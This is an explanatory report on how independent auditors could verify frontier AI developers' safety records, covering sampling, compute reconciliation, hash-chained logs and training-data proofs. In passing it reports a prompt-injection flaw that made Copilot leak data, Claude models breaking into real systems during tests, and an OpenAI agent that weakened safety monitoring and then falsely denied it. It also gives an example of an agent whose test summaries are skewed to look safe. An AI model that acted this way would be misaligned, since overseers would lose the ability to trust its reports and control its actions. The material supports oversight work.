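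When agents from several companies work together, someone has to keep the audit trail unbroken. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. Developers would build the logging, and deployers would configure it for their own use and protect the logs. This division is sensible, and it would have prevented the broken trail in the hiring example if the companies had adopted it.

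Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and these notes can explain an action that the tool log only describes. Ezell and colleagues discuss a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Its written reasoning might show which. But they caution that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, so an auditor should use the tool calls to establish what happened and treat the reasoning as tentative evidence of why.

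### Keeping logs without exposing users

The logs that help an auditor most are also the most intrusive, because they can contain job applications, medical questions and company secrets. Each extra month of storage also increases the amount of data a breach could expose. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. With the 30-day default, an auditor who visited once a year would find about 8% of the year's conversations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. An auditor can't test conversations that were deleted or never stored, and should report what share of the system's use those conversations made up.

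Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them or the agent does riskier work, such as handling purchases. Companies can also delete different parts of a record at different times. The employer in Lyon could delete applications after six months but keep the request number, score, model version, reviewer and time of notice for 16 months. An auditor could then check the process for the whole year, but could no longer judge whether an early applicant deserved 41 points.

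The employer can also replace each name with a code and store the key separately, so that the auditor can follow an applicant through every step without learning who she is. Someone would have to use the key to confirm that she received the notice, but only for the few cases in the sample. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also proposes encrypting sensitive fields and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The noise would barely affect an estimate of how often recruiters override the software, but it would make a single decision impossible to trace.

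The auditor can read the most sensitive records on the company's premises. The Illinois Act lets developers insist on this and restrict note-taking and copying. Its stated aims are to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but reading on site would also limit the exposure of users' conversations. But if the auditor takes no copy and the company deletes the log a month later, nobody can recheck the finding. The company should therefore lock the sampled entries against deletion until the period for challenging the audit has passed, and let the auditor take away hashes of those entries.

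## How an audit would proceed, from planning to published report

No auditor could read every training and deployment record that a large developer keeps, so an audit starts with a plan. Suppose an auditor is examining a developer's compliance with the Illinois Act in 2028. That year the developer released eight major models and made 10,000 smaller release decisions, such as rewording a system prompt, loosening a safety filter or exempting a customer from a filter. The developer's framework requires a test result and an approval for each.

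### Agreeing what to test

The auditor and the developer first agree on a contract that specifies which period and models the audit covers and which criteria it uses. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a period, so the contract should, and the next audit's period should start where this one ends. If one period ended in October and the next began in January, neither audit would cover a model released in November.

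The auditors then have to turn the framework's promises into requirements they can test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a written argument that the model is safe enough. The paper divides this promise into five controls, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a threat review every quarter and a meeting after each release. An auditor can check whether four threat reviews took place in a year and who attended. Grading the promise as written would take less work, but two auditors could easily give different grades. The auditor should still read some of the safety cases, because a company could hold every meeting and leave the document out of date.

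Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to set out their questions, measures and pass conditions before they see any results, so that they can't relax those conditions afterwards. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. An auditor can do both by recording each addition to the scope with its date and reason.

### Looking for weak records

The auditor next works out where the records are most likely to be wrong and where an error would do the most harm. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends planning the audit around the model's intended uses and potential impacts, and checking whether the company fixed the problems found in earlier audits.

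Auditors can predict some weaknesses in the records. Logs often have gaps in the weeks when a company moves from one system to another. If a score of 40% triggers extra safeguards, a recorded score of 39% deserves a closer look than one of 12%. An approval signed an hour before a launch that the chief executive had already announced also deserves a closer look.

### Access to documents, staff and systems

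The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, both entitle the auditor to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under them, plus whatever else is reasonably necessary for the audit. The Illinois Act describes the additional access only as "all materials". The FRONTIER Act adds records, personnel and systems, and requires timely access.

The difference would matter if a developer handed over its approval forms but refused to let the auditor question the head of safety or search the evaluation system. A federal auditor could cite the text, while an Illinois auditor would have to argue that the Act implies such access. That argument is fairly strong, because the Act also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to assess whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for its framework,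 which nobody can judge from an organisation chart. But Illinois has no rule about timeliness, and a developer that took six weeks to answer each request could hinder the audit nearly as much as one that refused.

Both texts let the developer restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing materials, and require the auditor to work on its premises. In an adequacy assessment under the federal bill, the restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the assessor's report must describe any material limit on access. Neither condition applies to the compliance audits, so a developer could arguably ban notes altogether.

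If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. For instance, an auditor who never saw the log of a weapons test would not accept that the test took place. They also recommend quick independent mediation, so that a dispute over one database doesn't hold up the whole audit.

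Existing reviews of Anthropic show how widely access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. According to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors in October 2026, along with company hardware and a workspace. An auditor with that access can look up a record as soon as a question arises, without having to request it from the team that may have recorded it incorrectly.

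### Protecting secrets and keeping evidence

Developers have good reason to worry that auditors could misuse what they learn. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a security flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access sensitive banking data at Capital One. The paper suggests vetting reviewers, limiting each one to the files they need, logging what they open and using guarded reading rooms. Brundage and colleagues add monitored, company-issued laptops and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

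The auditor, however, needs evidence they can consult after the visit. Suppose the auditor reports that four of 59 approvals were late, and the developer replies that only two were. An auditor who was not allowed to take notes could rely only on memory. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it, which is impossible under a ban on notes.

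A sensible compromise is to keep the working papers on the developer's premises, in encrypted storage that only the auditor can open and the developer can't delete. The auditor would leave with the record numbers, the hashes and a conclusion on each item, which would be of little use to a thief. The contract should state how long the storage lasts and who may order it opened. Extending the federal bill's five-year retention rule for adequacy assessors to compliance auditors would remove most of the uncertainty.

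Logging what the auditor opens can also show managers what the auditor may ask about in interviews. If they learn on Monday that the auditor has opened three files about an abandoned model, they have until Tuesday's interviews to prepare their staff. The company's security team should therefore hold the log and share it with the audited teams only if it suspects a leak.

### Walking through the process with staff

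In a walkthrough, the auditor tests whether controls are well designed and also learns which records exist. Suppose an engineer demonstrating a real change mentions that staff on call at night release urgent changes directly and fill in the form the next morning. The written procedure doesn't mention this route. The auditor checks the deployment log, finds that 200 of the year's 10,000 changes were released this way, and puts those 200 at the top of the list of risks.

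Employees may not be so forthcoming. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that they may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They may also own shares that would gain value from a launch. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell the reviewer. It also counts casual conversations as a source of information. An auditor who spends a week in the office is more likely to hear about the night-time route than one who sends a questionnaire to the compliance team.

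### How many records to test

A person has to make some checks, such as whether a test was relevant to the change it supposedly covered. The auditor can't do this 10,000 times, so they check a random sample of records. The sample size depends on how many improper decisions the auditor is willing to risk missing.

If a proportion *p* of all decisions are improper, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is proper is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them are all proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

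(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a 5% deviation rate, *n* = −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59

For a 1% deviation rate, *n* = −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299

If all 59 sampled decisions are proper, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 10,000 decisions were improper. Almost 500 could still be improper. If the auditor samples 299 decisions and all are proper, that limit falls to just under 100.

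A single deviation weakens the conclusion. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from a guide by the American accountants' institute, puts the upper limit on the deviation rate at 1.0% for a sample of 300 with no deviations, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. An auditor who finds one deviation in such a sample therefore cannot show that the rate is below 1%, even though only 0.33% of the sample was improper.

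Auditors in other fields often accept less certainty. Guidance from the US housing department, HUD (2011), lets auditors of its programmes use 90% confidence and tolerate an exception rate of 5%, with a sample of 48, or 10%, with a sample of 23. (The formula gives 45 and 22, slightly fewer than HUD's sampling software.) An exception rate of 10% would be alarming for tests of whether a model can help make weapons, though it may be tolerable for housing paperwork.

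The formula assumes a large population. If five of 100 decisions are improper, a sample of 45 is enough for 95% confidence of finding at least one of them. If there are only eight major releases, the auditor should examine all eight.

### Three improper decisions in 10,000

Random sampling often misses rare problems. Suppose three of the 10,000 decisions were improper, and one of them switched off a filter against biological weapons requests for a month. A random sample of 299 covers 2.99% of the decisions, so it has a 97.01% chance of missing that one.

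Chance of missing all three ≈ 0.9701³ ≈ 91%

Chance of finding at least one ≈ 9%

To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to examine about 6,300 decisions. An auditor who examined 299 and found none improper could still truthfully report that fewer than 1% of decisions were improper, but readers would learn almost nothing about the danger from that.

A better method is to choose records by risk. If all three improper decisions were among the 200 night-time changes, an auditor who read those 200 would find every one with less work than the random sample took. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, makes the general point that a well-designed sample can achieve its purpose with fewer items. The auditor may guess wrong about which records are risky, so they should also take a random sample of 299 from the other 9,800. They must report the two results separately. If 12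 of the night-time changes were improper, it would be wrong to apply that 6% rate to the whole year.

Software can check some things in every record. Within minutes, it could compare all 10,000 approval times with the release times. This would catch all three improper decisions if the approvals were late, but none if the approver had signed on time without reading the test result.

A full check also depends on having all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.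 Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 299 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them.

An auditor would still want to know how many incidents such a scan misses. Finding all four known cases is only modest evidence that it misses few, since a scan that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help little, because serious incidents are rare. The auditor could learn more by adding 50 realistic fake incidents to a copy of the data and counting how many the scan finds.

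### When one deviation matters more than a thousand

An auditor who finds a deviation has to establish why it happened, whether it happened elsewhere and what it led to, and then decide whether it is material. Illinois and the federal bill both require the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations", but neither text defines these terms.

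Financial auditors can often start from an amount of money, such as a percentage of profit, but AI auditors have no such unit. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet agreed on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new certification. A workable test for records would be whether a deviation could have let a dangerous model or change through, or could alter a reader's view of the developer's safety claims.

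| Deviation in 2028 | Number | Is it material? |
|---|---|---|
| The approval form lacks the approver's job title | 1,000 | No, if the system shows who signed |
| The approval of a major release came after launch | 3 of 8 | Yes, because the control failed repeatedly |
| The developer released a major model without a weapons test | 1 | Yes, even if a later test was reassuring |
| Someone deleted a failed test result | 1 | Yes, and it casts doubt on the other results |

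"Substantially complied" could refer to the share of requirements the developer met or to whether it achieved what the requirements were for. By the first reading, the developer in the earlier example complied almost perfectly, because it handled 9,997 of 10,000 decisions properly. But it also left a biological weapons filter off for a month, which is the kind of failure its framework exists to prevent. The second reading makes more sense for catastrophic risk, although it leaves more to the auditor's judgment. To limit disagreements, the auditor and the developer should list, before testing starts, the requirements that allow no exceptions.

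A developer could receive a favourable audit and still face a lawsuit over a deviation recorded in the audit. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and the penalty clause doesn't include the word "substantially".

### Letting the company correct the facts

Before finishing the report, the auditor should show the developer a draft. The developer may know that a release date is wrong, or have a test result that the auditor never saw. The auditor should test any new evidence as carefully as the rest, especially if it appeared only after an unfavourable draft. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

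A developer might also ask for softer wording or a milder conclusion, which the auditor should refuse. Readers can judge the process better if they know what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, and wrote that they had made only minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions. METR (2026) went further with its review of an Anthropic risk report from February. It published both the original review and a version updated for the changes Anthropic planned to make, each with an appendix on how the two differ.

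If the developer fixes a problem after seeing the draft, the report should keep the finding and mention the fix. The auditor should set a deadline for comments, perhaps ten working days. In Illinois the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but the 30 days don't start while the two sides are still arguing over a draft.

### What the report must contain

The Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit have almost identical lists of required contents. The federal adequacy assessment has its own.

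| Subject | Illinois and federal compliance audits | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Problems | Material deviations, with explanations and reasons | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness |
| Remedies | Recommendations for better compliance | Corrective actions needed for adequate protection |
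| Internal controls | Detailed assessment, including the power of senior staff | Covered as part of governance |
| Method | Methodology and nature of the information reviewed | Scope, materials and methods |
| Period covered | Not listed | Required |
| Limits on the work | Not listed | Required |
| People | Names of those involved, and any conflicts of interest | Certification that the assessor is qualified and free of conflicts |
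| Signature | Lead auditor | Lead assessment partner or equivalent |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois Act does not define "internal controls." One auditor might cover only the release approvals, while another might include who can read the weights. Neither compliance audit has to state its level of assurance. A good auditor would include the missing items anyway, along with the size of each sample and the number of records it came from. A finding of no late approvals means little unless readers know whether the auditor checked six approvals or 600.

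METR's published reviews are useful examples. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives exact dates for its assessment window. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see which evidence they could check.

### Who sees the full report

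In Illinois the developer receives the full report and decides what to redact. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Within 30 days it must publish the redacted report with a high-level summary, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

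Officials may therefore see no more than the public does. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act exempts full reports and the auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some full reports, but it didn't specify how.

The federal bill is much better on this point. A developer that redacts its compliance report must send the Under Secretary for AI Security a full copy. The assessor sends each adequacy report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold unfavorable findings. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within another 30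 days. The bill has no such procedure for compliance audits.

A published audit report may include the conclusions but redact the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that table, readers might have thought the conclusions rested only on the evidence in the published text.

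Illinois should let auditors tell the public when a redaction has made a report misleading. Its Act requires the developer to justify its redactions but doesn't give the auditor this power. The developer also writes the summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that such a summary is fair. To attest that the redacted report is fair as well, the auditor would need to see both the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

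### Checking the repairs

The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that each corrective action addresses a specific finding and that the company tests the model again after a repair. If the developer promises to send night-time changes through the normal queue, the auditor should later look for any that still bypass it. Auditors also need to see a new control used enough times to judge whether it works. If a developer with eight major releases a year changes its approval form in October, it may use the new form only twice before the year ends, which is too few times to show that the change worked.

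Illinois requires recommendations but no follow-up, so the next year's auditor would have to follow up on them. In the federal adequacy assessment, the assessor has seven days to give an opinion on the developer's planned repairs. The developer must send that opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

### How often to audit, and whether findings go stale

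Suppose a developer improperly releases a model on January 10, 2028. The table shows when the public might learn that the release was improper, assuming that an annual audit takes four months after the period ends, a six-monthly audit takes two, and a review after a release takes one, and that the developer publishes the report 30 days later.

| Timing | When the public learns | Best suited to | Main weakness |
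|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Late May 2029 | Governance, training and controls that change slowly | Nearly 17 months' delay |
| Every six months | Late September 2028 | The same, at companies that change quickly | Staff spend much of the year answering auditors |
| After a release or incident | Mid-March 2028 | Tests and approvals of a particular model | Someone must recognise and report the event |
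| Continuous | Depends on the publication rule, though an alert could come the same day | Settings, access logs and versions in use | Cost, false alarms and reliance on the monitoring software |

More frequent and more thorough audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and that continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. A large developer can afford this, but there may not be enough qualified auditors to do it everywhere.

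A common objection is that AI companies change too fast for periodic audits to be useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, 113 days earlier. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the risk report didn't cover. The review could have told someone only a little about whether Anthropic's newest model was safe in November.

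The objection is much weaker for findings about past conduct. If a developer skipped a required test in March, regulators can still act on that in December. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That finding is still useful for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next judgment about a threshold. Findings about controls also stay useful longer than findings about models, because a company may release several models under the same approval process.

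The auditor can prevent some misunderstandings by writing "the developer tested all eight models it released in 2028" rather than "the developer tests its models". Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance when the facts behind them change. For example, an auditor could approve a release process on condition that the developer keeps the same evaluation system and approval rules. If the developer replaced the evaluation system, a public register would mark the conclusion as out of date until the auditor had checked the new system.

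## How an auditor can tell whether the records are true and complete

The company under audit writes nearly all the records that the auditor reads. If its staff leave out a failed test or invent a passed one, the records may still agree with each other, so even a careful reading may not reveal the problem. The auditor needs evidence that the writers of those records didn't control, such as a supplier's invoice, a former employee's account or the released model.

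The most useful evidence depends on what has gone wrong. METR found what looks like an honest error in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited an internal survey about the use of the company's models. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Anyone with the individual responses could catch such a mistake by recounting them. Fabrication can be easier to catch than omission, because a forger has to invent every trace that a real test would have left.

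| Problem | Example | Check most likely to catch it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A summary treats a missing survey answer as a "no" | Recalculate the result from the original data | The auditor sees only the summary |
| Omission | A log lists one of five test runs | Compare the log with chip use, invoices and staff accounts | The missing runs left no trace elsewhere |
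| Fabrication | A report describes a test that nobody ran | Ask for the model's raw answers, or repeat the test | The forger invented the raw answers too, and guessed the score well |

### Matching chip time to training runs

In a reconciliation, the auditor compares two independently kept records of the same activity and looks for an explanation of every difference. To check training records, the auditor can compare the developer's description of its models with a cloud company's bill for the chips.

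Suppose a developer reports that it trained one large model during the year, with 200 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 20 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Operations = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The developer rented 20,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so we assume these averaged 40% of their top speed.

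Cluster speed = 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

Training time = (2.4 × 10^25) ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 3 million seconds, or about 35 days

The cloud company billed for the whole cluster for 150 days.

Operations possible in 150 days = (8 × 10^18) × 150 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

Operations to explain = 1.04 × 10^26 − 2.4 × 10^25 ≈ 8 × 10^25

The developer could therefore have trained a model above the Illinois Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, although the model it reported is far below that. The gap alone isn't suspicious, because a developer might well pay for 150 days of chip time to produce a 35-day run. IBM estimated that the final pre-training run accounted for only a fifth of the cost of its Granite model. The auditor would ask what the cluster did for the other 115 days, and might end up with this account.

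| Use of the cluster | Equivalent full days | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported training run | 35 | Job log and checkpoints |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 45 | Job logs, matched to the model inventory |
| Answering customers' requests | 30 | Traffic records and customers' bills |
| Idle time and repairs | 15 | The cloud company's fault reports |
| No explanation | 25 | None |

In 25 days the cluster could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had used all of them to train the reported model further, the model's total would be 4.1 × 10^25, still well below the threshold. But they would also be enough to train a second model with about 70% as much computation as the first, so the auditor should keep asking until someone explains what the cluster did during those 25 days.

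The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. At 30% of top speed, 150 days would allow only 7.8 × 10^25 operations, and the total passes the Illinois threshold only if the chips averaged more than about 39%. Chips can also work roughly twice as fast with less precise numbers, which some developers use for training. The auditor can narrow the range by checking how long the reported run took. For that cluster, a 35-day run implies about 40% of top speed, and a 46-day run implies about 30%. The six-operations rule counts only the parameters used for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total.

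If a developer owns its chips, the auditor can use purchase records and electricity meter readings instead of rental bills. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 20,000 of them use about 100,000 megawatt-hours in 150 days. The reported run would account for about 23,000 megawatt-hours. The auditor should also search the company's payment records for other cloud suppliers, because records that fully match one supplier's bills can still omit a cluster rented from another.

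Brundage and colleagues warn that this kind of accounting is technically difficult, and expect auditors to take claims about computing power on trust in less intensive audits. A rough version is still worth doing because it could reveal a large undisclosed model, though it would almost certainly miss a small change to a known one. Fine-tuning with a thousandth of the original computing power would occupy this cluster for 50 minutes, which nobody would notice in a 150-day bill. That much fine-tuning could be enough to make the model answer dangerous questions it used to refuse.

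### Invoices, interviews and repeated tests

Suppliers keep their own records of what they sold, so an auditor can use them to check whether a developer's files are complete. If the developer paid an outside laboratory for five weapons evaluations but its files contain only three reports, two are missing. The auditor should take the number of payments from the developer's finance system and ask the laboratory directly to confirm it. Invoices from data vendors and labelling firms can reveal gaps in the data manifest in the same way.

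Interviews work best before the auditor reveals what the records contain. An engineer who sees a log with one test run may agree that there was only one. If the auditor first asks two engineers separately how many times the team ran the test, and both say "four or five", the auditor has good reason to search for records of the other runs. People misremember, so the auditor should use their answers only to guide the search.

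Some omissions leave no invoice and involve only two or three people, so an auditor may not find them unless one of those people comes forward. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the most demanding audits, suggest paying bounties to people who disclose unaccounted-for computing power. Bounties might attract false claims, but a tip that names a date and a machine is quick to check. Reports should go to the auditor or a regulator, because an employee is unlikely to report a missing test to the manager who may have removed it.

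The auditor can also repeat an evaluation on the released model. Suppose the developer recorded a score of 30% on a weapons test and the auditor gets 37%. If each side used its own random set of 200 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about nine percentage points, so the two results are compatible. With 2,000 questions each, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three points, and the auditor would need another explanation. The developer might have used different prompts, left the safety filters on, or tested a different version.

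Repeating a test can't prove that the original test took place, because a guessed score may be close to the repeated result. The repeat is also reliable only if the developer can't recognise the auditor's questions, since it could otherwise send them to a safer model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in test environments where the developer can't observe or influence what they do.

### Logs that reveal later changes

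Anyone with permission to edit an ordinary log can change a score without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log prevents this by using the previous entry's hash to calculate each new entry's hash.

Hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H stands for the hash formula. Here are three runs of a weapons test, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | New hash |
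|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1 scored 43% | None | 7b2e |
| 2 | Run 2 scored 41% | 7b2e | d90a |
| 3 | Run 3 scored 38% | d90a | 15fc |

Suppose the company's limit is 40% and a manager changes the first score to 37%. The hash of entry 1 is now 08c3, which doesn't match the 7b2e stored in entry 2. The manager can hide the mismatch by recalculating the hashes of all three entries, which takes less than a second. But the last hash will then no longer be 15fc. If the logging system sent 15fc to the auditor on the evening of the third run, the auditor will notice that it has changed.

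The log therefore offers little protection unless someone outside the company regularly receives the latest hash. If the company sends it daily, a dishonest employee has at most a day to rewrite an entry undetected. Sharing the hash is easy because it takes up almost no space and reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. Hash chains are an old and reliable technique, so a developer could start using them for test results and release approvals within weeks. Covering every system in the company is much harder. Brundage and colleagues require tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure only at the highest of their four audit levels, a level they considered infeasible in January 2026.

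A hash chain preserves whatever staff wrote, true or false. If the manager had typed 37% in the first place, the chain would have protected the false score just as well.

### Checking which data trained a model

Repeating a whole training run would be too expensive, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that developers probably wouldn't reveal the data and weights needed to do this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a cheaper set of tests called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order the model saw it, the training code and the checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether that data could have produced each checkpoint from the one before.

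One test is to retrain a small segment of the run. For example, the auditor loads checkpoint 40, trains it on the data recorded as coming next, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint 41. The two won't be identical because the hardware introduces small random differences. The auditor therefore measures how far apart they are relative to how far the weights moved between checkpoints 40 and 41.

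Error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance each moved from checkpoint 40

If the weights moved 10 units in each case and ended 0.4 units apart, the error is 0.04, and small hardware differences may explain it. If they ended 9 units apart, the error is 0.9, and the developer's account of that segment is almost certainly false. Somebody has to choose a limit between these values. The stricter the limit, the fewer false records it will miss, but the more true ones it will flag.

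Retraining takes too much computation to do for every segment, so Choi and colleagues add a test that needs only a small sample of the data from each one. A language model briefly does better on text it has just been trained on than on similar text it was never trained on, and the advantage then fades. If the developer claims that the model was trained on a set of articles between checkpoints 40 and 41, the advantage on those articles should jump at checkpoint 41. The researchers found this pattern in experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of small open models.

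A dishonest developer might still construct a false history that passes. It could start the supposed run from weights very close to the finished model, or invent data that steers the weights towards it. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the random starting weights and the order of the data before training begins. An auditor can't add this protection to a run that has already finished, so a developer that wants it in 2028 must prepare in its next training run.

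The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computing power needed for the original run. For the 35-day run above, that would be about 11 hours on the same cluster. Reliability is a bigger problem than the extra computing. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the method can withstand every attack, and researchers had already found ways to forge some earlier proofs of this kind. The method will also almost certainly miss a change to only a few pieces of data, so it is better at catching a false account of a trillion tokens of web pages than a small undisclosed collection of virology papers. The auditor must have full access to the data and weights, because Choi and colleagues left the problem of keeping them secret to later work.

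### Checking which model and which chip did the work

An auditor who tests a model over the internet can't normally tell which model is answering. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve that could solve this. The developer first publishes a commitment to a model, which works like a fingerprint of its weights, and can then produce a cryptographic proof that those weights generated a particular reply. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, and so establish that the model under test is the one the head of safety approved.

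FlashProve takes far too much computing to use for every customer's request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. But an auditor needs proofs only for a sample of requests. At the reported speed of 110 tokens per second on one chip, generating proofs for 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes. Checking them would take a little over two hours.

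The prototype's makers don't promise that the published method, the version they verified mathematically and the code that runs are exactly the same. A valid proof covers only the auditor's own requests. If the developer publishes a different commitment for each customer, it could serve the approved model to the auditor and another one to everyone else, so the auditor should insist on a single public commitment. The proof also covers only the model itself, so the auditor would need other evidence of which safety filters were running around it.

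An auditor can use hardware attestation to check what software a chip loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. The auditor checks the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer. This can confirm that a genuine chip loaded the approved training software, for example a version with logging switched on. The auditor can't use it to find out what an unregistered chip elsewhere was doing.

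Existing chips can do some of this. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips to run evaluations that kept both sides' secrets, though only with small systems that weren't in production. The highest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe includes attestation across whole data centres. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the auditor would miss a supply chain compromised before the chips arrived.

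### Why no proof can reveal an unlogged event

All these methods depend on a record that somebody chose to make. Suppose an engineer copies the weights to a spare machine, runs a weapons test there, dislikes the result and doesn't record it. The hash chain is still intact because nobody added or changed an entry. Proof-of-training-data and FlashProve would also give correct results, since the engineer changed neither the training run nor the model that customers use.

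The best defence against missing records is to make it hard to run a job without creating one. The software that assigns chips to jobs could refuse to start a job until it has written a numbered entry to a log the engineer can't edit. If someone with higher permissions later deleted the entry for run 3, the auditor would see a gap between runs 2 and 4. The engineer could still use a machine outside that system, so the auditor also needs a list of every chip the company owns or rents and what each is used for.

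Small jobs are still hard to detect. A test of 1,000 questions might occupy one server for an afternoon, which uses too little power to stand out in an electricity bill. To find jobs of this size, the auditor depends mostly on staff who are willing to talk.

### Records that AI agents write

AI agents now write many of the documents an auditor reads, such as test reports, change notes and incident summaries. An auditor should be at least as cautious about an agent's account of its own work as about an employee's. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

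The auditor can compare the agent's account with a log of its tool calls, provided that a separate system keeps the log and the agent can't write to it. Suppose an agent wrote 400 summaries of test results, and the auditor recalculates every score from the raw answers. Only six summaries (1.5%) are wrong, but all six make the model look safer than it was. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all six favouring the model would be 1 in 64. The auditor should find out what instructions the agent had and whether anyone rewarded it for passed tests.

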